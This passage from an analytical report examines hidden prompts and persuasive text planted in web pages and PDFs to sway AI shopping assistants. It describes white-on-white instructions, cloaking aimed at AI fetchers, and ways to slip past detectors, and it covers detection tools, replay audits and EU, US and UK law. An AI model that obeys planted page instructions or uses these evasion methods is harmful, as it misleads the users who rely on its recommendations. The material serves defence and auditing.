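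The perfect detection rate is weaker evidence of PhantomLint's accuracy than it looks, because Murray found most of the real documents by searching Google for phrases common in hidden prompts, and PhantomLint's list contains much the same phrases. A prompt with unusual wording would have been less likely to enter the test set and less likely to trigger the tool. PhantomLint may also have missed prompts in the conference papers. ICML's organisers had reported hidden prompts in some accepted papers, but the tool found none, though the writers may have removed them before publication.

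The 0.092% false alarm rate comes from academic PDFs, which don't have folding menus or screen-reader labels. Only two of the real web pages in the test had no hidden prompt, far too few to estimate a rate for the web. Even if the same rate applied there, a general search would produce mostly false alarms. Khodayari and colleagues found prompts on about eight pages per million, so a scan of a million pages would raise about 920 false alarms for at most eight real cases. An investigator would have to read them all, but an assistant that dropped each flagged passage would lose only an occasional paragraph.

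On a 2021 laptop, PhantomLint took an average of 68 seconds per conference paper and 44 seconds per document in the set of real prompts. A recruiter screening CVs could accept that delay. A shopper would wait more than seven minutes for an assistant to check ten pages one after another, so the assistant's provider would have to use more machines or check pages in advance.

A detector can also check how the browser displays each piece of text. *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes a prototype that reads the final style of every element, mainly its opacity and font size. The prototype needs no image or OCR, but each new hiding method requires a new rule. Text in a font with blank letters would pass these checks, because its size and opacity are normal. The scan by Khodayari and colleagues used more rules of this kind, including checks for clipping and overlapping elements.

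Either method has to run before text extraction discards the evidence. *CrackedPDFs* tested detectors on 973 PDFs with hidden prompts and 973 harmless ones made from the same originals. A detector that used both the file's structure and its text classified 95.9% of them correctly. A standard prompt-injection classifier given only the extracted text missed many prompts. Another text-only model scored perfectly, but further checks showed it relied on quirks of the dataset.

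The successful detector scored the PDF with the prompt higher than the harmless one in all 973 pairs. It still made mistakes when it judged files one at a time against a fixed cutoff, much like the filters in GEO-BENCH. The researchers generated all the PDFs themselves and do not claim that the detector would do as well on real ones.

### Honest text that nobody sees

PhantomLint rarely flags legitimate hidden text, such as a menu, because that text is unlikely to contain a command to ignore previous instructions. However, the tool's reliance on a list of ten phrases makes it a poor fit for commercial hidden text. The casino blocks offered fast payouts and promotional codes, which resemble none of those phrases, so the tool would probably skip them without making an image.

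An investigator could drop the phrase check and list all invisible text, including legitimate text such as menus, collapsed answers on help pages and screen-reader labels. Menus and collapsed answers would be easy to dismiss because a visitor can reveal them with a click, which isn't possible with a paragraph placed far off the screen. Screen-reader labels are often off the screen too, but they are usually short and describe a nearby button or picture, unlike a hidden paragraph that praises a camera and links to a shop.

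These signs are not always conclusive, because a seller can put "best camera of the year" in a label or a collapsed answer. They are more useful for choosing which passages to investigate than for deciding who is guilty.

An AI provider could avoid having to judge the purpose of hidden text by giving its model only the text that OCR can read on the rendered page. This would remove hidden claims as well as hidden instructions. But it would also remove image descriptions and text in closed panels, such as a shop's delivery terms. The model would still receive visible claims, which were the most successful kind of edit in the SIREN tests.

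### Pages that change with the visitor

PhantomLint extracts the text and makes a picture of the page from the same copy. A site that cloaks, or sends different copies to different visitors, can send the tool a clean copy, in which the text and picture match, and send the hidden prompt only to AI assistants. Detecting this requires comparing the copy an assistant receives with the one a browser receives.

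That comparison is harder than it sounds, because headlines, advertisements and prices change between any two visits. In their study of cloaking, Chen and colleagues found that a simple comparison flagged 7.2% of sites by chance. Their tool, Parallax, makes one browser visit before the agent's visit and another after it, then calculates

unexplained change = difference between the agent's copy and the closer browser copy − difference between the two browser copies

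Each difference is scored from 0 (the same main text) to 1 (no shared phrases). If the agent's copy differs from the closer browser copy by 0.30, and the two browser copies differ by 0.25, only 0.05 is unexplained. A second measure counts added words, so that a single planted sentence isn't missed on a long page. Parallax also makes a third browser visit at a random point in the sequence. The researchers used these visits to measure how large the unexplained difference gets by chance, and set the thresholds so that chance would flag at most 1% of sites. In a controlled test, the tool found 97% of the differences they had planted.

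They then visited the 10,000 most popular sites both with an ordinary browser and with the same browser identified as ChatGPT's page fetcher. The fetcher received the same page in 74% of cases, a different page in 5% and a refusal in 21%. A refusal can change a recommendation by removing an honest source, though it can't plant a hidden prompt. A different page may have an innocent explanation. Some sites prepare a finished version for visitors that don't run JavaScript, because the normal version would look almost empty to them.

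An outside tester can copy a fetcher's name but not its network address, and sites may check both. Anthropic's real fetcher retrieved 77% of the pages that were blocked when researchers imitated it. Therefore, only the provider has a reliable record of what its assistant read.

That record would also help with text that loads late. Khodayari and colleagues waited 30 seconds for each page to finish loading, so they would have missed text that a script added after a minute. Most assistants would miss it too, since few would wait that long. A more practical trick is to change the page between the assistant's visit and the inspector's. Checking the saved text defeats both tricks, but the inspector still needs a browser's copy from about the same time to know what people saw.

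### Persuasion as a warning sign

Suppose an investigator has the right copy of the page and finds only a glowing product description. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, first posted in May 2026, look for signs that such a text is trying to win an argument with the model. A language model acts as judge and scores the text from 0 to 1 on five kinds of persuasion:

- appeals to authority, such as a pile of certificates and endorsements
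- appeals to popularity
- pressure to buy quickly
- attacks on competing products
- a story or chain of reasoning that leads to "choose this one"

A plain fact, such as one safety certificate or a normal star rating, should score low. If m is the highest of the five scores, the overall score is

S = the larger of (the weighted average of all five scores) and (0.5 + 0.6 × (m − 0.65))

The second part applies only when m is at least 0.65. The system flags a text when S reaches 0.55. The judge scores in steps of 0.1, and a highest score of 0.7 gives an S of 0.53 while 0.8 gives 0.59, so the system flags a text when at least one kind of persuasion scores 0.8 or more. Two simpler checks look for improbable strings and for descriptions stuffed with search terms. SCI-Defense moves flagged items to the bottom of the ranking and records the reason, which a seller could use in an appeal.

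Yu and colleagues tested it mainly on 1,152 texts made with Jin and colleagues' method of repeated revision. They set the limits on separate data and then kept them fixed. The table includes some of their smaller tests of other methods.

| Text | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Imitation reviews (Jin and colleagues' method) | 96.2% |
| Reasons to prefer the product (Jin and colleagues' method) | 89.6% |
| Added claims of authority or popularity | 100% |
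| Invented quotations | 69.8% |
| Invented citations | 12.7% |
| Made-up statistics | 2.7% |
| A more confident tone | 2.1% |
| A long list of possible uses | 0.8% |
| Honest descriptions and pages | 1.2% |

On the texts it was designed for, SCI-Defense is a big improvement on the GEO-BENCH judge. In the catalogue of 10,000 products in which 100 sellers cheat, if all the cheaters used Jin and colleagues' method, SCI-Defense would flag about 93 of them and 119 honest sellers. The GEO-BENCH judge, facing a different method, flagged 22 cheaters and 594 honest sellers. More than half of the sellers SCI-Defense flagged would still be honest, and each would drop to the bottom of the list.

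The researchers also compared SCI-Defense with two blunter defences, which change every description before the model ranks it. Paraphrasing the descriptions pushed 4.0% of honest products out of the top three, and cutting them to 500 characters pushed out 4.5%. SCI-Defense pushed out 0.6%. SCI-Defense and cutting each blocked 104 of 105 successful attacks, while paraphrasing blocked 98.

The results are weaker outside online shops. On passages from web pages, tested with just 96 queries, SCI-Defense caught only 50% of the texts that gave reasons and 77% of the imitation reviews. The manipulated web pages sounded less like sales pitches. The same small model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the attacks, ranked the products and judged the texts, and a model may recognise its own family's writing more easily. A larger OpenAI model made the same decision on 98.9% of a sample, but no other company's model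 was used as a judge.

A simple length check did almost as well as SCI-Defense at first, because the manipulated texts were more than three times as long as unmanipulated ones. When the researchers shortened the attacks to a normal length, the length check became useless. Shortening also cut the attacks' success rate from 51% to under 20%, but SCI-Defense stopped few of those that still worked. A seller who settles for a smaller advantage can therefore often avoid detection.

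The judge doesn't check whether a claim is true. It would probably pass an invented battery life in a plain list of specifications, because such a list is not persuasive writing.

### Demoting pages written for AI models

In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (September 2026), Li, Shao and colleagues consider a harder case, in which someone rewrites a page to suit an AI model's preferences without adding false statements or instructions to the model, so a fact-checker or prompt filter has nothing to find. The rewriting adds features such as statistics, citations and an authoritative tone, which good pages also have.

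Their system, GEO Defender, acts twice. First, a small model reorders ten search results and passes the top five to the assistant. The researchers trained it on examples in which the original page should rank above its rewritten version, as should another honest page on the subject. For a question q and page d, they measured how far training had moved the page:

r(q, d) = log(new ranking probability / old ranking probability)

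A positive adjustment r promotes the page, and a negative one demotes it. Training widens the gap in r between the honest page and the rewritten page. Another term keeps r similar for the two honest pages, so that the model doesn't just push a single page to the top.

Second, the assistant receives written guidance on using its sources. A language model drafted it by comparing the defence's successes with cases where it had let a rewritten page through or rejected a good one. Some rules describe warning signs, and others protect honest pages that resemble rewritten ones. The assistant can use a source normally, keep it as a fallback or ignore it.

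The researchers built the system from only 36 examples and tested it on 616 others, using five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The share of answers that used the rewritten page fell from 50.3% to 6.2% on average. It also fell substantially for four rewriting methods the system had not seen before. With the defence, answers used honest pages 94.1% as often as in a search without any rewritten page, compared with 87.8% without the defence. A general warning about manipulated sources did much worse. On GPT-5.5, it reduced use of the rewritten page only from 45.5% to 36.4% and lowered use of honest pages from 89.7% to 71.7%.

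These figures probably understate the harm to honest sites. The 50.3% is only a compliance rate. Since half of the ten pages reach the assistant, an ordinary page may have a fair chance of being used even if nobody rewrites it. A fall to 6.2% could leave the page worse off than if its owner had never rewritten it.

That penalty may be reasonable for a cheat, but the owner of an honest page might use the same software to add accurate statistics. Li and colleagues accept that optimisation and manipulation use the same mechanism and differ only in intent, and their ranking model receives only the text. Their test had no category for honestly optimised pages, so we can't tell from it how many of them the defence would push far down the rankings.

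Separating instructions from retrieved data, as LLMON's labelled blocks are meant to do, could stop an assistant from following instructions in a page. It would not help with these texts, which work without instructions.

### Removing the text and asking again

An audit can avoid the question of whether a text looks manipulative and measure what it does. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Record the question, the answer, the model's version and the full text of every page that reached the context.
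2. Put the question to the model many times with the saved pages, each time in a new conversation without memory.
3. Delete only the suspect text and do the same again. Alternating between the two versions prevents a model update from affecting just one of them.
4. Count the answers that recommend the link, using a definition chosen beforehand, so that a warning about the link doesn't count as a recommendation.

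Auditors need to repeat each test because assistants give inconsistent answers. ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026) reports an experiment by the marketing agency Fractl in which about half of the suggested brands changed when researchers asked the same question twice. Suppose an assistant recommends a link a quarter of the time, whether or not the page contains hidden text. If an auditor runs one test with the text and one without it, there is a 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 19% chance that the assistant will recommend the link only in the test with the text, making the text look effective.

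In an invented audit, the assistant recommends the link in 62 of 200 answers with the suspect text and in 38 of 200 without it. The rates are 31% and 19%, a difference of 12 percentage points. The uncertainty is

standard error = √(0.31 × 0.69/200 + 0.19 × 0.81/200) ≈ 0.043

95% interval = 0.12 ± 1.96 × 0.043 ≈ 0.04 to 0.20

The interval excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the true effect could be anywhere from about 4 to 20 points. With the same rates but only 20 answers for each version, the interval would run from −15 to 39 points, too wide to be of much use. Narrowing it to about 4 points either side would take 800 answers for each version.

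Even a clear result does not show that the hidden text caused any particular recommendation. The assistant recommended the link 31% of the time with the text, and would still have recommended it 19% of the time without it. If the text never prevents a recommendation, it caused about 12 of every 31, or 39%. A seller accused over one answer could fairly reply that the assistant would probably have recommended the link anyway, but that would not explain the increase in total recommendations.

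A third version, with the whole page removed, would show what the visible part contributes. If the assistant then recommended the link in 36 of 200 answers, the visible text would seem to add about one percentage point and the suspect text most of the rest. Replacing the suspect text with neutral words of the same length would test whether its content matters or only the extra length.

All 400 answers in the main comparison concern one question and one set of pages. A general claim about camera questions would require testing many of them, with a margin of error that reflects how much the effect varies between questions. Yu and colleagues calculated their intervals this way, by resampling whole queries instead of individual texts. An auditor who tests 20 harmless passages should also expect about one of the 95% intervals to exclude zero by chance, so a surprising result is worth retesting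 on new answers.

### Who can run the test

The audit requires the text that the model received and a way to give the model an altered version of that text. Few people have both for the assistants that shoppers use.

| Tester | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's provider | Everything in the context | Any page, on the finished assistant |
| A developer using Anthropic's tools | The text extracted from each page | Saved pages, returned to Claude as search results |
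| A researcher running an open-source agent | Everything in the context | Any page |
| The owner of the suspect page | The page and the server's log | The live page |
| A shopper or journalist using a chatbot | The answer and the sources it lists | Only the question |

SIREN found that an outsider can run this test on Claude but not in the same form on ChatGPT or Gemini. Testing Claude through developer tools is also not quite the same as testing the Claude app, which has its own instructions and may have memories of the user.

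The workarounds change what they are meant to measure. If a journalist pastes the page into a chat, its text arrives as the user's message instead of a search result, and the model may be more likely to follow it. If the journalist puts two copies of the page on a new website, the assistant can still read the text as web content, but the copies lack the original site's reputation and the assistant may never find them without the address. The owner of the suspect page can edit the original, but may be the person who planted the text.

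### Bad links without a known cause

Outsiders can still count AI assistants' bad recommendations. Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeits, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy the products of 151 brands, including Lululemon and Birkenstock. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* ("ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity send shoppers to fake shops"), reports that Podqi collected 6,795 answers in two rounds in September 2026 and published the results in November.

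Podqi counted any mention of a risky site, even in a warning. Of the answers that mentioned one, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% told the shopper to avoid it. Since about 9% of all answers contained a risky site, roughly 5% recommended one. Risky sites included shops impersonating a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits and abandoned web addresses, which are harmless until a fraudster takes them over. Podqi sells protection against such sites, so it has an interest in defining them broadly. Even so, 5% is a lot for a question as simple as where to buy shoes.

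These figures don't show why the assistants chose the sites. A page might have contained a hidden prompt, but a fake shop might also have ranked well in an ordinary search or looked convincing without any hidden text. Questions about regional shops and international shipping produced risky sites in 16% of answers. Sometimes the assistants made up regional sites for brands that had none, with no page behind the claim, and removing hidden text would not prevent that.

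The share of answers with risky sites fell from 12% in the first round to 7% in the second. The assistants may have improved, or search engines or web hosts may have removed some of the fake shops between rounds. Podqi had no saved pages to replay, so it could not tell these explanations apart.

Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) describes a similar test from June. The company asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for the login pages of large banks and retailers, and found malicious links in 1.7% of 2,905 answers. The rate is lower than Podqi's partly because Netcraft asked about bigger brands and counted only sites that attackers controlled. In one case, the first link in Copilot's answer led to a fake Wells Fargo login page.

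Netcraft sees its results as confirmation that criminals are using generative engine optimisation. That is plausible, since the new links led to working scams, while its 2025 research mostly found unclaimed addresses that the models had invented. But a scam site can appear in search results without being written for an AI model, and Netcraft did not test the pages with and without the suspected optimisation.

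The two kinds of audit would work better together. A broad survey like Podqi's can find the few hundred answers worth investigating, and a provider could then look up which pages the assistant had read for each one. If no page mentioned the fake shop, the model probably invented the link or learned it in training. If a page did, the provider could remove any hidden text, ask again 200 times and check whether the shop still appeared in the answers.

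## The laws and platform rules that apply

An audit can show that hidden text changed an assistant's recommendations, but not whether hiding the text was unlawful. In a hypothetical case, a hotel's website contains two lines of white text on a white background. The first instructs AI assistants to send travellers to the hotel's own booking link. The second claims that guests voted it the best hotel in the city, although no vote took place. A traveller asks an assistant where to stay, books the hotel on its advice and pays €60 more for two nights than a similar hotel nearby would have charged.

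The invented vote probably breaks ordinary consumer law in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom. Those laws are harder to apply to the order because it makes no claim about the hotel. The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI, but it probably doesn't apply to the hotel.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU AI Act's *Article 5* lists the practices that the EU forbids outright. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divides the ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), into four conditions, all of which must hold:

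1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

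White text on white fits the term "deceptive" better than "subliminal". Most of the Commission's examples of subliminal techniques are stimuli that reach a person's senses, such as images flashed during a video or speech masked by other sounds, which the brain may process without the person noticing. The traveller's brain never processes the white text. "Deceptive" covers false information that has the effect of deceiving people, and the assistant repeats a claim about a vote that never happened. The ban can apply even if no human intended the system to deceive. However, the Commission makes allowance for a system that gets facts wrong incidentally, if its provider has warned users and built in safeguards. An assistant's maker could argue that repeating a planted claim is that kind of error.

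The third condition is easier to meet because, as in consumer law, an authority only has to prove that the technique was likely to appreciably impair an average person's decision, not that any particular traveller changed their booking. A paired test would show the effect on the assistant's answers, and experiments suggest that many people follow such answers.

The case against the hotel fails on the requirement of significant harm, because an extra €60 is a small, one-off loss. The European Commission considers the scale of the harm, which would total €1.2 million if 20,000 travellers each lost that much, but it also says the effect on each individual should always be material and significant. Many small losses may therefore never qualify. The case against the fake 1win site is stronger, because the Commission's examples of financial harm include a chatbot that offers fraudulent products.

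### Does the hotel "use" the assistant?

The Act doesn't define "use". The European Commission reads the word broadly, to include building a system into one's own services and any misuse of it, foreseeable or not. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the hotel misuses the assistant by feeding it a false claim.

That argument probably fails, because the Commission applies the ban to providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and deployers, who use one under their own authority. Having that authority means taking responsibility for the decision to deploy the system and for how it is used. The hotel didn't decide to deploy the system or how it would be used. The Commission also wants the bans read narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

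The hotel would be a deployer if it ran its own chatbot and told it to mention the invented vote. It might also count as a deployer if it had an AI system write the white text, because the guidelines mention deceptive AI-generated content as a possible breach. It seems odd that the same false sentence could then meet the first condition if a model wrote it but not if an employee did.

"Summarize with AI" buttons like those Microsoft (2026) described are a closer case, because the company behind the button writes the visitor's message to the assistant. But the visitor still chooses to click, and another company runs the assistant.

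The Commission also expects the assistant's provider to build in safeguards against misuse that it can reasonably foresee, as far as the measures are feasible and proportionate. A provider with no defence against hidden text could hardly claim that this misuse was unforeseeable, since Microsoft (2025) used white text on a white background to illustrate how instructions might reach an assistant such as Copilot without the user seeing them. A regulator would still have to show that significant harm was likely.

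The bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act took effect in February 2025, and national authorities could enforce them from that August. A year after the bans began, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no announced enforcement and described supervision as fragmented in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, an amendment in July 2026 added two bans to Article 5, but they concern sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. Courts have moved faster against hidden text in their own files. Masnick (2026) reports in *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* that a Connecticut judge ordered a plaintiff to explain why he should not be sanctioned for white text in his filings addressed to AI models.

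### European consumer law

Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a regulator has to prove much less. The directive applies to any trader, whether or not the trader uses AI, and the European Commission points out that it does not require significant harm. It covers any conduct directly connected with promoting a product to consumers, and the definition does not require the consumer to see the promotion.

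Under the directive, false information is a misleading action if it is likely to make an average consumer take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken. The invented vote fits this definition well. The hotel deceived the traveller even though the assistant relayed the claim, because the hotel wrote it for assistants to pass on.

The instruction to recommend the booking link contains nothing false, so a regulator would have to treat it as a misleading omission. Misleading omissions include hiding the commercial intent of a practice when the context does not make it obvious. The traveller sees what looks like the assistant's own judgement and cannot know that the hotel dictated part of it. This argument is reasonable but less certain, because people expect a hotel's website to promote the hotel.

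The directive also has a blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so that a regulator need not prove any effect on consumers. Three entries come close:

- **Paid ranking.** A company that provides search results must disclose when someone has paid for a higher position. The hotel paid nobody, so this entry doesn't apply. It could catch an operator that secretly sold places in its answers, if a court accepted that a chatbot's answer is a list of search results.
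- **Advertising disguised as editorial content.** A trader may not pay for promotion in the media without making the payment clear. This could apply if the hotel paid a travel magazine for a favourable article, but a line on the hotel's own website isn't editorial content.
- **False reviews.** A trader may not submit false consumer reviews or commission someone else to do so. If the white text posed as a guest's review, the hotel would be in serious trouble.

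The last entry matters because imitation reviews were among the most effective texts in Jin and colleagues' experiments, and sellers who use them are among the easiest to prosecute.

### Duties on platforms and broadcasters

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label advertisements and to name the advertiser and whoever paid. It defines an advertisement as information that a platform is paid to promote. The hotel paid the assistant's operator nothing, so the Act does not treat the recommendation as an advertisement or require the operator to label it. Secret paid placement would meet the payment test, but a private chat fits poorly within the Act's definition of an online platform, which is a service that stores and publishes its users' material.

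Very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also assess the risks their services create for society. The European Commission notes that they should consider deliberate manipulation of the service. Hidden text that skews a search engine's AI answers looks like an example. This duty could lead a large search engine to look for such text, but it doesn't apply to the hotel.

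Article 9 of the EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive, which covers television and video services, bans subliminal advertising outright. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* links this ban to the AI Act's treatment of images flashed too quickly to notice. If the hotel flashed its name for a fortieth of a second during a video advertisement, it would break the directive even if nobody booked a room. White text on its website falls outside the directive, which covers images that accompany a programme or a video. EU law is therefore strictest about flashed messages, the older technique, although the evidence that they sell anything is weak.

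### The United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably about something that matters to their decision. An invented vote meets that test if assistants repeat it to travellers.

The closest guidance on the hidden instruction is the FTC's 2015 policy on native advertising, meaning advertisements that look like the articles or search results around them. The policy says an advertisement can be deceptive if it misleads people about its source, even when every claim about the product is true. Here, the traveller takes the recommendation for independent advice, but the hotel dictated it. However, the policy assumes that the consumer sees the advertisement, and a court would have to accept that the assistant's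 answer was the hotel's advertising.

The FTC's endorsement guides help less. They require advertisers to disclose any material connection, such as a payment, that they have with endorsers of their product. The hotel has no deal with the assistant's maker, so it has no connection to disclose. However, the FTC could seek civil penalties for an invented quotation from a guest under its 2024 rule against fake reviews and testimonials.

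Section 5 also covers unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Travellers cannot avoid text they cannot see, and the FTC has long held that a small loss to many people can be substantial. The losses of the 20,000 travellers who each lost €60 would therefore carry more weight than they do under the AI Act. But only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so travellers who wanted to sue would have to rely on state consumer laws.

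A rival hotel could sue under the Lanham Act, the federal law on trademarks and false advertising. It would have to show that commercial advertising contained a false or misleading statement of fact, that the statement tended to deceive customers on a point that matters, and that it harmed the rival's own sales or reputation. The invented vote is a statement of fact, unlike the order to the AI assistant. A vague boast such as "the best hotel in town" usually isn't one either. US courts call such boasts puffery and dismiss them because reasonable customers discount them.

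That reasoning works badly when the reader is a model, which may repeat an unsupported boast as if it were a considered judgment. The rival would have a stronger claim if it relied on what the assistant told travellers rather than on how a person would have read the white text.

The rival's other difficulty is proving that its lost bookings are connected to the hidden text. A lawsuit has one advantage over an outside audit, because a party to a US case can subpoena the operator's record of what the assistant read.

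If the white text named the rival, so that the hotel appeared in searches for it, trademark law might also apply. In *Brookfield v. West Coast* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled that a company could not put a competitor's trademark in its website's metatags, the invisible labels that search engines then relied on. Later decisions have narrowed the theory behind that ruling, but the case shows that a court can hold a company liable for words that visitors never saw.

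### The United Kingdom

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced Britain's earlier unfair trading regulations in April 2025. It kept most of the European scheme, including the rules on misleading actions and omissions and a list of practices that are always unfair, so the analysis of the hotel is much the same. The invented vote is a misleading action if it is likely to affect an average consumer's decision, and the order may count as hiding commercial intent.

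Enforcement has changed most. The Competition and Markets Authority can now decide that a company has broken the law without going to court, and can fine it up to £300,000 or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This is a more realistic threat to a single hotel than Article 5 of the AI Act, because the authority does not have to show significant harm or that the hotel used an AI system.

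### What search engines and assistant makers forbid

Google's spam policies for site owners list white text on a white background, and most of the other styling tricks, as examples of hidden text abuse. Google exempts tabs, collapsible sections and text meant for people who use screen readers, so the purpose of the text matters as well as its visibility.

Since 15 May 2026, Google's general definition of spam has included attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* describes the change as a clarification that extended existing rules to AI answers without adding new ones. Google could still act against the hotel even if the hotel says its text was for ChatGPT, which isn't part of Google Search, because Google's own systems can read the same line and Google reserves the right to act against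 spam of any type.

The policy is less clear about claims in metadata, which isn't meant for visitors on any website. Under Google's separate rules on structured data, site owners should not describe content that doesn't appear on the visible page, which would rule out the invented vote.

Google can lower a site in its results or remove it. It doesn't issue fines, but losing search traffic may hurt a hotel more than a fine would. Suppose the white text brings in 50 extra bookings a year, while ordinary Google searches bring in 1,000. If Google removed the site for a year whenever it found hidden text, the hotel would lose on average once the yearly chance of detection exceeded 5%. The threat matters much less to a promoter who has put casino links on somebody else's hacked site, because the site's owner suffers the penalty.

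Microsoft explicitly banned prompt injection earlier. Search Engine Land reported in 2024 that Bing's guidelines for site owners now covered it and that offending sites risked demotion or removal. In February 2026 Microsoft rewrote the guidelines to cover Copilot's answers as well as Bing's results. According to Search Engine Journal, the new version expanded a brief mention of prompt injection into a full section on attempts to interfere with the language models behind both products. The hotel's instruction clearly falls under that section.

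The new guidelines also accept generative engine optimisation as legitimate. They advise site owners to state facts directly, keep each page to one topic and put essential information near the top. But they class language designed to trigger citations as a form of keyword stuffing. A visible ranked list that puts the hotel first could be legitimate optimisation or keyword stuffing, depending on whether someone wrote it for readers or for Copilot.

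A button that prompts Copilot to remember a company as a trusted source also looks like an attempt to interfere with Microsoft's models. But Microsoft's response to the companies behind such buttons was technical, according to Search Engine Journal. Microsoft also did not name them, which spared them bad publicity that might have deterred others.

The terms of the companies that make assistants are a weaker tool because they bind only those who agree to them. These terms commonly forbid users from bypassing a service's safeguards, but the hotel can publish white text without opening an account. If it used an account to test drafts on the assistant, as the attacker in the tests on Claude did, the operator could close the account. The operator could also refuse to cite the hotel's website, even without a contract.

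### Author, tool seller and operator

The table gives the likely position of each party, assuming that a regulator or rival can prove the facts.

| | Hotel that hides the text | Company that sells the tool | Operator of the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Probably not liable, as neither provider nor deployer | Not liable, unless it provides or uses an AI system that deceives people | Liable only if significant harm is likely and its safeguards are inadequate |
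| EU and UK consumer law | Liable for false claims, and perhaps for orders | Liable if it acts for the hotel | Liable if it secretly sells recommendations |
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | Liable for false claims, and perhaps for orders | Perhaps liable for supplying the means to deceive | Liable if it misleads users about paid answers |
| Lanham Act | Liable to rivals for false statements of fact | Hard to sue | Hard to sue over text it did not write |
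| Search engines' rules | Lower ranking or removal | Penalties for its own site only | Not applicable |

The hotel is the obvious defendant because it chose the words and gains from the bookings. Hiring a marketing agency would not free it from responsibility. EU consumer law treats anyone acting on a trader's behalf as a trader, so the agency could be responsible too.

A company that only sells software doesn't deal directly with the traveller, and its responsibility depends largely on what the software is for. Nobody would blame the maker of a general website editor because a hotel used it to hide a prompt in white text. A package is harder to defend if its sample template already contains an instruction for the assistant to remember a brand as an expert. Under one US legal theory, the FTC can pursue a company that gives others the means to deceive. The FTC used this theory in 2024 against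 Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool that could produce false reviews, but set aside the resulting order in December 2025. British law is firmer on fake reviews because its ban also covers those who offer services for producing them, but it has no equivalent ban for hidden prompts.

The operator usually passes on the hotel's text but is also a victim of it. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in the United States and the liability rules of the EU's Digital Services Act protect companies that merely carry other people's words. An assistant does more, because it selects the hotel's claim and restates it as advice, so neither law is certain to protect the operator. The operator's fault still matters, though. It is hard to call an operator careless over one line that got past reasonable filters, but much easier if a rival hotel had reported the line months earlier and the operator had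 done nothing.

### Should there be a new rule?

The best argument for a new ban is that current law makes a regulator prove too much. Legality under consumer law mostly depends on what a practice did, or was likely to do, to a consumer's decision. For hidden text, a regulator must show that an assistant read it, that it changed the answer and that the answer could change a booking. Showing this for even one question can take hundreds of test answers. A new entry on the EU and UK blacklists could forbid traders to hide text from people in order to influence an AI system's recommendations. A regulator would then need only the page's code and evidence of the text's purpose. The ban on subliminal advertising in video already works this way. The new entry would also cover hidden instructions and boasts, which current law handles badly.

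The best argument against the rule is that it would miss most of the problem. Visible claims seem to work at least as well as hidden ones, so a seller could comply by making the hidden text visible. Models also already ignore many hidden commands, as Jessier argued in Search Engine Land. A new offence in consumer law would not help identify whoever placed the casino blocks, nor would it deter someone willing to break into a museum's website.

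The objection about visible text is a good one, but it doesn't justify leaving the legality of hidden instructions unclear, because travellers, rivals and journalists can at least check visible text. A narrow ban with Google's exemptions for menus and screen readers would have little effect on honest businesses, since few of them have a reason to hide text meant for machines from their customers. But it would probably achieve less than requiring operators to keep a record of the pages behind each recommendation for a few months and give it to regulators on request. Regulators could also use that record to pursue false claims in visible text, which existing law already forbids.
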